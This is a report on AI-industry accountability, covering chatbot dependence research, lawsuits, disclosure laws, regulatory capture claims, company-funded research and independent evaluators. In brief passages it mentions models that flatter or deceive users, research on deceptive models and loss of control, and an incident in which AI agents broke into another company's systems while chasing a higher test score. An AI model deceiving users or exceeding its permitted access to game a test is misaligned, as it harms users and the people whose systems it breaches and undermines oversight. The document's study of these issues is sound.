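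These examples show that companies sometimes publish unflattering findings, but outsiders cannot count the unpublished studies, so it is unclear how often companies withhold bad news. Publishing a damaging paper can also serve a company's interests. Delaney and colleagues note that a reputation for safety helps attract staff and customers, and a warning about models in general may harm a company less than evidence that its own product has injured someone.

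## User, model or company: who is held responsible for AI harm

The idea of "responsible gambling" leaves gamblers to do much of the work of preventing harm. The AI industry's nearest phrase, "responsible AI", refers to what developers do. According to *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), Google defines it as a process involving human oversight, due diligence and feedback, though there is no universal definition. This difference in meaning is only weak evidence against the parallel with gambling, because responsible AI practices are largely voluntary and a company that promises to be responsible can still blame the user when something goes wrong.

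People explain harm from AI in four main ways, and each explanation suggests different remedies.

| Source of the harm | Example | Remedies it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or vulnerable users | A lonely person comes to rely on a chatbot | Warnings, break reminders, lessons in using AI, counselling |
| Malicious users | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Refusals, monitoring, account bans, prosecution |
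| Faulty models | A model flatters or deceives its users | Better training, testing, research on how models work |
| Company decisions | A company releases a model before testing it properly | Design standards, liability, approval before release, limits on pace |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same event. If a chatbot flatters an unhappy teenager for hours, the teenager may be vulnerable, the model may be faulty, and the company may have known about the fault. Blaming the model and blaming the company both locate the problem in the product, but a faulty model is a reason for more research, while a bad decision by the company is a reason to ask why it didn't wait for that research. The distinction rarely arises with slot machines, because their makers set the odds and the speed. AI developers cannot fully control how their models behave, so "the model is faulty" is often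 an accurate description rather than an excuse.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Dependence on chatbots is the closest parallel to problem gambling, because the product harms the person using it and the company may profit from heavy use. The incentive is weaker than a casino's, since a flat-fee subscriber who chats more costs the company more in computing power. Doctors also have no agreed diagnosis for AI addiction, and Chalkidis and Søgaard note that neither of the main diagnostic manuals listed it as of 2026.

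OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use in early 2025. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. It also compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, and collected 4,076 survey responses. Even among the heavy users, most people rarely or never showed any given sign. A small minority showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

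OpenAI held these records. Nobody read the conversations for the study, which protected users' privacy but left outside researchers unable to check the software's labels. But the company published the instructions it gave the software, so others can apply the method to conversations they have collected.

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial by seven MIT researchers and four from OpenAI. It covers the 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 recruited. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though some used it less. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

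People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. However, the researchers did not assign how long people spent using it, so loneliness may have made people chat more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also could not compare using ChatGPT with not using it.

Unexpectedly, among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using either the engaging or the neutral voice were less dependent than those using text. This is evidence against the simple claim that a more human-like chatbot is more addictive. But if a design harms people by keeping them in conversation longer, this comparison leaves that harm out. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. Comparing them at equal time is like comparing fast and slow slot machines only among gamblers who had placed the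 same number of bets.

Fang and colleagues' recommendations covered both users and the product. They wanted people to learn about the psychological effects of AI, and they described traits that could help platforms identify vulnerable users, much as responsible gambling programmes try to do. They also recommended research on guardrails, and suggested that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone used it more and encourage them to see other people.

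### Other evidence on dependence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At 700 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size in mid-2025, that would be about a million people. As with problem gambling, the problem sounds smaller as a percentage than as a headcount.

The estimates also depend on how dependence is defined. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI use, does not count long conversations, use in many areas of life or emotional attachment as dependence if the user still functions independently. This definition avoids treating every enthusiastic user as ill, but it leaves out people who are less severely affected. Gambling researchers have the same disagreement, with some counting disorders and others counting harms.

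Existing questionnaires may not measure dependence well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared them with young adults' own accounts and found some mismatches, particularly on time spent. If this finding holds, a company that measures dependence by hours of use could miss some people who need help and flag others who don't.

Users often mention the product's design when they describe their experiences. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) divides addictive use into escapist role-play, companionship and the compulsive pursuit of answers. One user complained that an app reminded people of "the love that we shared" when they tried to delete their accounts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations with AI companions. One participant told a chatbot romantic partner, "You mean so much to me". The paper found that a chatbot's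 expressions of care may reinforce a user's reliance on it.

Addiction to AI friendship apps seems to depend on both the user and the product. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe Marriott and Pitardi's survey of almost 600 Americans who used these apps. Loneliness and fear of being judged were linked to addiction, but so were the app's constant availability and agreeableness. Like most research on this subject, the survey relied on self-reports at one point in time, so it cannot show which of these factors causes addiction.

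### Reminders, age limits and engagement features

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls the next month. Later that year it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. Such grants would resemble casino funding more if they paid for studies of how people in distress talk to chatbots, which keep attention on the user, than if they paid for tests of a less flattering chatbot.

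Like the British betting slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop", a chatbot's break reminder leaves the product unchanged and asks the user to stop. Chalkidis and Søgaard compare such reminders to the disclaimers on tobacco, alcohol and betting products, and expect addicted users to ignore the reminders. They favour enforced limits for the most vulnerable users, such as teenagers who use chatbots heavily. They point out that companies already cut off people on free plans after a certain amount of use, though for financial reasons. However, an enforced limit could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

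In November 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, stopped open-ended chats for people under 18. This age limit went well beyond a warning, but it did not protect adults and relied on the company knowing a user's age.

Companies could also change the features that keep people talking. Chalkidis and Søgaard observe that chatbots often end a long answer by offering to say more, and they believe this is meant to prolong the conversation. They suggest training models to ask questions that make users think for themselves, and to recommend stopping when someone seems too reliant. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown these changes work, and that companies have little financial reason to make them.

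California's legislature settled for the milder remedy in SB 243, its law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use, but legislators removed that provision.

A company could compare these remedies by randomly assigning consenting users to a break reminder, a less engaging design, both or neither, and following them for several months. Unlike the 2025 trial, this experiment would show whether changing the product protects people better than advising them.

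### Lawsuits over product design

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They accused the company of distributing "a defective product" and failing to warn parents about known dangers, according to TechSpot. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

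In a court filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

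This is the closest an AI company in these cases has come to the language of responsible gambling. It resembles what staff at the gambling venue told a woman, that staying out was her responsibility. But a court filing is limited evidence of how a company understands harm more generally, because a defendant's lawyers have a strong incentive to dispute who caused it. The 100 referrals also wouldn't settle whether the product was safe. They could show that the safeguards worked as designed, or that the safeguards were badly designed because they let the conversations continue.

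Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and she too argued that the product was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the boy's death. A trial can also make public documents showing why a company chose a feature, as litigation did for tobacco, and a settlement can prevent that.

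### Disclosure and approval before release

AI companies disclose information about their products mostly through system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and safety frameworks, which explain how a company evaluates catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that laws in California and New York require developers to publish both. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

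A system card has a different purpose from the odds printed on a slot machine. Regulators, journalists and outside experts can use it to press the company to change its product. Few people will read one before asking a chatbot for advice, and reading it would not protect them from somebody else's cyberattack. Disclosure of this kind need not make the user responsible for avoiding harm.

Its main weakness is that a company can publish a worrying result and release the model anyway. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the developers decide what goes in them. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A framework can therefore comply with the law without mentioning dependence, because dependence harms people individually and not in a single incident.

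Anthropic accepts in its full policy framework that disclosure is not enough (Anthropic (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which must meet binding safety rules (Quartz (2026)). In June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The Decoder reports that the proposal would let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk.

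If a company needs approval to release a model, it must first show that the model is safe, whereas if the government only has the power to block a model, the company can release it unless officials find a sufficient danger. The dispute over the Reno model involved a similar question about the burden of proof.

Approval before release would work better for some dangers than others. Testers can check in advance whether a model helps with biological weapons, but dependence may take months to develop, and Phang and colleagues warn that even their 28-day trial may have been too short to detect meaningful changes. To prevent such harm, a regulator would also need to monitor products in use and have the power to order changes.

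### Company leaders and catastrophic risk

The strongest evidence against the gambling parallel is that AI companies often describe their own products as dangerous. Alignment researchers look for faults in models, including tendencies to flatter and deceive. Phang and colleagues warned that models "(or their creators)" might have an incentive to manipulate users' emotions, and most of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI. By contrast, the chair of Britain's bookmakers' association blamed problem gambling on the individual.

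Company leaders have also accepted that their own decisions matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that how dangerous AI is depends largely on what its developers decide, and also on how societies govern it. The essay proposed legislation based on five principles:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- They must test the models and submit to audits.
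- Outside evaluators must work inside the companies.
- The law must limit how quickly AI can be used to build more powerful AI.
- Governments and companies must control the overall pace of development.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports two more specific proposals from Amodei: that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training as well as releases. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove that their safety measures worked before building smarter systems. VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

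These statements sometimes followed an actual failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new abilities. Even here, he made society partly responsible for adapting to the product, but he also accepted that the company may need to slow down.

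None of this happened in the gambling cases, where companies preferred voluntary codes and donations. But the AI companies' proposals mostly concern catastrophes. The four dangers in Amodei's June proposal do not include dependence, misleading medical advice or harm to children. Anthropic would leave states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection, and says that complying with a federal law should not by itself protect a company from state lawsuits. So its June framework neither blocks nor provides for action on everyday harm. A company can sincerely hold itself responsible for catastrophic risk while its lawyers, or another company's, blame a user for a death.

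Not everyone who holds companies responsible wants to regulate them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it was up to developers to make their technology safe, but also that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The concern is that large companies can afford audits and delays that would badly hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic had a lot to protect. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that it was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf supports regulation but does not think Amodei should decide what it looks like.

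Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Hashim feared that passing a weak law would forestall a stronger one.

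Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that made a million people dependent on it would not qualify, however much harm it did. The bill would also override some state AI laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic said the draft represented policies it had advocated since June. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after criticism.

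In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha argues that Amodei was already calling for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That timing is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, because it makes it less likely that he adopted the position to protect a lead. It doesn't show that the rules would be fair, since even a sincere proposal can benefit the company that makes it.

The effect on competitors depends on the rule. California and New York apply their main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most start-ups. Anthropic also proposed penalties tied to a company's global revenue, so the largest firms could pay the most. The waiting period preserves the leader's advantage without increasing it. If one company finishes a model on 1 January, a competitor matches it on 1 March, and each must wait 90 days before using its model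 to build the next, the first can start on 1 April and the second on 30 May, still 59 days behind. A temporary ban on any model better than the best existing one would instead give competitors time to catch up.

Companies also risk little by publicly supporting regulation while no law is likely to pass. In September 2026, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The amendments companies then seek will be better evidence than their leaders' essays, because they will show which limits the companies accept when those limits might bind them.

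## Company grants, data and access for outside researchers

Researchers outside the AI companies often need things that only the companies can supply, such as money, computing credits, unreleased models or records of how people use a product. Companies also offer internships, consulting work and jobs. Data can help a researcher more than a grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that leading journals prefer studies with large datasets, so researchers who are given access to a company's data gain an advantage over their peers.

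The terms of this support determine how much influence the company gains. A company that names the topics it will pay for can change what a field studies. If it has the right to approve publications, it can stop an unwelcome result, and a confidentiality agreement can hide the result's existence. Researchers on short grants have a reason to please the funder if they hope for another grant. Even routine terms can affect findings. Social media companies typically require researchers to delete from their data any post the company has removed, which makes harmful content look rarer than it was.

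### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known count of academics' ties to technology companies, though it is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla examined 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, searching their websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table leaves out professors who had published too little about their funding to classify.

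| Professors | Had received direct funding | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure counts even one student internship as a tie, so it measures contact with industry over a whole career rather than current dependence on it. It also omits 16 ethics researchers whose histories were unclear. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%. The same uncertainty puts the share of all professors with direct funding between 29% and 73%.

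Of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 (58%) had received direct funding, the same share as among those who had written about ethics. Companies may therefore have been funding AI research in general rather than trying to win over their critics.

The count also does not show whether the money changed what anyone studied. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics who need grants will adjust their projects to suit the companies that fund them, and support this with a comparison to the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers set up a research council in 1954, as evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was reaching the public. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million on outside research, which produced nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The council also sought out research that blamed lung cancer on other things, such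 as keeping pet birds. The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

There is less evidence about technology companies. Lawsuits produced files that exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but no comparable files exist for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent. They rely partly on press reports, including one that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because academics who discussed early drafts had insisted that peer review would protect them. The four universities they studied are among the richest in the field, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, a fact disclosed in the paper, and this would count as a tie by the paper's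 own measure.

Google used similar reasoning when it dismissed a critical report on its payments to academics because Oracle, a rival, funded the group that wrote it.

More recent counts cover papers rather than professors. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language technology and found that 44 had an author at a company. In the social media sample published in 2026, 49% of papers had an author with recent industry ties. Neither figure can be compared with the Grey Hoodie count to see whether ties have become more common among professors, because that count covered their whole careers.

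Companies have continued to add programmes. Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI's grants for research on the economic and social effects of AI went to groups across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. OpenAI also started a fellowship for outside safety researchers in 2026. Waters (2026) notes in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* that such fellows usually have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings.

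### Who chose the topics and winners in three grant schemes

OpenAI kept the most control in its Superalignment grants, which it launched in 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The grants offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and research costs. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's side, which would mean that OpenAI ran the whole programme but paid for at most half of it.

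OpenAI's list of the topics it most wanted to fund included interpretability, using AI to help people check other AI, and how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Applicants could propose other topics. Every topic on the list treated the model as the thing to fix, and none concerned the company's own decisions or the effects of its products on users.

OpenAI also chose the winners. Under its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, the company asked for a short progress email every quarter and said it might pay some longer grants one year at a time, after a light review. It expected researchers to make their results public, which counts in the scheme's favour. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, it promised winners a shared chat group and office hours with its researchers. This contact could help students new to the subject, but it could also spread the company's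 view of which problems matter. The student fellowship lasted one year, with only a hope that the programme would continue. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Several philanthropic donors contributed to its budget of more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute initially administered the fund independently, as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on how to test frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

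Later rounds were open competitions on set themes. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 for cybersecurity projects lasting up to a year. It suggested topics, such as how much AI helps an attacker, and welcomed others within cybersecurity. The fund also promised that critics of its donors could still win. However, it paid only for research on models already in use, so grantees could not use the money to test a model in time to stop its release.

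In December 2025 the fund announced 11 more grants, worth over $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mostly concern biological threats, cyberattacks, deceptive models and the oversight of AI agents. None is about people becoming dependent on chatbots. The selection may reflect the philanthropic donors' priorities as much as the companies'. The announcement describes a "rigorous review process" but does not name who made the final decisions.

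By then the companies' own Frontier Model Forum had taken over the fund from its intermediary, Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

The Alignment Project gives donors the least control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote its research agenda and oversees project selection and access to computing and mentors. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Generation Digital's *OpenAI Funds Research* puts individual grants at £50,000 to £1 million. The project has not published a full breakdown by donor, but OpenAI has announced a contribution of £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The company said its money would pay for more projects without affecting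 which ones the institute chose.

| Scheme | Who paid | Who set the topics | Who chose the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropic donors | The fund, which Meridian ran until 2025 | The fund, by invitation and later by competition |
| Alignment Project | The British government, companies and philanthropies | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |

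Even the Alignment Project leaves donors some influence. They cannot reject a project they dislike, but they can decline to give again. They also chose to support a fund for alignment, which companies already study heavily, rather than one for research on harm to users.

OpenAI has since offered money for research on users too. The criteria for its *Teen development research grants* include the ability to produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies. Applicants who study ChatGPT may have an advantage, which could help fill the gap in research on products in use. But OpenAI also considers how well a project complements its internal research, which gives the company some say over which parts of the gap outsiders fill.

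Companies can gain from a grant whatever the study finds. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms*, researchers own their work but agree that the company may use their names and projects in promotional material. Tobacco companies used their grants in a similar way. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school the tobacco research council had supported.

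### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult problems that mathematicians had written to test AI models. OpenAI had funded the project, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the funding.

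OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was holding back some problems to test models independently.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement, and its funding does not make the problems easier. But until 20 December, people who read about FrontierMath had no reason to suspect that an AI company had paid for the test and could see most of it. The confidentiality clause also kept contributors from deciding whether to work on a project OpenAI was funding.

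### Meta's studies of the 2020 US election

Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In one of them, some users stopped using Facebook for several weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. If leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time, well below the standard 5% threshold.

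However, the researchers tested several outcomes, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If someone runs 20 tests on things that have no effect, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05. Researchers therefore adjust their results for the number of tests. A common method is to rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank. If the second-smallest of ten p-values is 0.015, its adjusted value is 0.015 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.075.

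The election team's own adjustment gave a q-value of 0.076, which means that about 7.6% of results at least this strong could be expected to be false alarms. The team had set a limit of 5%, so it did not count the effect on votes as significant.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast this strictness with Meta's research on the benefits of its products. A Meta study of well-being accepted p-values below 0.1, and studies that found Facebook increased voter turnout used the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.015 meets both thresholds, so under either one the result would have counted as evidence that Facebook affected how people voted. The adjusted p-value meets the 0.1 threshold.

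This contrast is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bias. Different teams carried out the studies, and a study that tests only one outcome needs no adjustment. The election researchers also reported openly, in their paper's summary, that leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump but that the effect missed the threshold they had set in advance.

The academics' main defence is that they preregistered their work, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results. They offered this as assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". It is a good answer to the charge that they picked a strict threshold to make this result disappear. They also took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content.

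But preregistration cannot control what the company does during a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced it during the study period, and that the journal's reviewers did not know about them. They compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. Meta had good reason to act before a tense election, so it may not have aimed the measures at the research, but they could still have made its platforms look less harmful than usual.

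The experiments' short length was another limitation. If social media makes people more extreme over several years, a few weeks away may not reverse it, especially when their friends are still using it. A small effect from a short break is therefore weak evidence that the platform does little harm.

Meta also had a say in who did the research and what they tested. The two academics who led the project already had ties to the company. They could choose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing programme. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission". He considered the research rigorous, but did not think future collaborations should copy the arrangement.

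### Undisclosed ties in AI policy and philosophy

Readers can allow for a company's influence only if they know about it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise an article arguing that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting far-reaching AI policies. Five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

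Casper and colleagues picked out this one article as an example of the industry's involvement in calls for evidence-based policy, so it can't show how common the problem is. The article also called for incident reporting and for outside attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, so it was not simply a case against regulation. But it advised policymakers on rules that could affect the authors' own companies, and its readers needed to know that.

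Disclosure appears to be poor in technology research more widely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand recipients of Meta grants or fellowships on the company's research blog, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one recipient can write many papers on the funded subject or none. Some researchers named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute this to weak norms rather than deliberate concealment.

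In July 2026, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor, who co-wrote that analysis of technology research, and Craig Callender organised an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. According to extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), the request covers free access to data or models, as well as money, jobs, investments and close personal relationships with company employees. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) reported about 170 signatures, and an editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the proposal.

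UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as saying that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years. Some journals already had broad disclosure rules. In *Publishing ethics*, for example, Cambridge University Press asks authors to disclose financial, professional, contractual and personal relationships that could influence their work.

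Several philosophers with company ties supported the proposal. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether journals would eventually refuse to review such work. Callender replied that the letter sought only transparency, though there were options between disclosure and a ban. The University of California, for example, lets its researchers accept tobacco money but subjects it to a special review. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden of reporting every conference trip someone else paid for.

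Victor Kumar accepted the case for disclosure but thought the letter had misjudged the main source of bias. Kumar argued in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Open Questions) that most work on AI ethics already criticises the technology, because journals and grant-makers reward philosophers for finding problems. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the field more balanced. Kumar also objected to asking for disclosures on papers published under older rules.

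Callender answered that a small amount of funded work can have a large effect. Public and nonprofit bodies paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, but the industry still used its own studies to influence politicians and the press. This is a good reply if companies promote the work they fund, but it does not refute Kumar's point that careers can also reward criticism. Neither gave figures on how philosophers' conclusions vary with their funding. Researchers have also run experiments on whether disclosure changes how readers judge a study.

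### Why researchers accept company support

Some questions are impossible to study without a company's help. Only Meta could switch off features for thousands of its users and measure what happened. Academics also struggle to build their own versions of company products. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that training a model with 11 billion parameters (its adjustable internal values) cost well over $1.3 million, and they called that size modest by 2023. The Superalignment fellowship's $75,000 for computing and research would have covered less than 6% of that cost. In Aitken and colleagues' sample of 100 papers, 87 used at least one ready-made model, and companies produced nearly all such models.

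Industry support may also improve research. Aitken and colleagues mention an earlier study in which industry-funded academics published more than others and said the money let them pursue more novel questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that working with companies can bring academic ideas into products. Aitken and colleagues caution that their own figures show that the field relies on companies, not that companies have captured it.

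When outside researchers refuse a company's support, its own researchers can also end up as the only people with the evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that academics who want to examine these systems critically may have to accept a conflict of interest to get access. They would allow industry money for technical problems but not for research on how technology affects society. The two are hard to separate in AI safety research. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a technical problem, but the answer also bears on whether the company should release the model.

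The data companies share does not always include what researchers need. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four outside teams data on teenagers' use of its platform, but not the specific content they saw, shared or responded to. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's internal research had found that material that came close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could study how long teenagers spent on the platform but could not check that finding.

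## Independent evaluators and philanthropy built on AI wealth

An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Evaluators can examine confidential material without taking company grants, which could limit the companies' influence over research. But they need a company's permission to see that material, and some of their donors own shares in AI companies.

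### Who pays the evaluators

METR says on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. At least one donor, Schmidt Sciences, has a link to AI wealth, as it is the charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

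METR does not name Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, among its donors, but Gyges (2026) traces an indirect connection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient funded that programme. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

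METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It used to be less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Other evaluators still accept this money. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, has taken donations from employees at leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of people who choose to fund an audit of their own employer, but many of them probably also hold shares in the company, which a damning audit could make less valuable.

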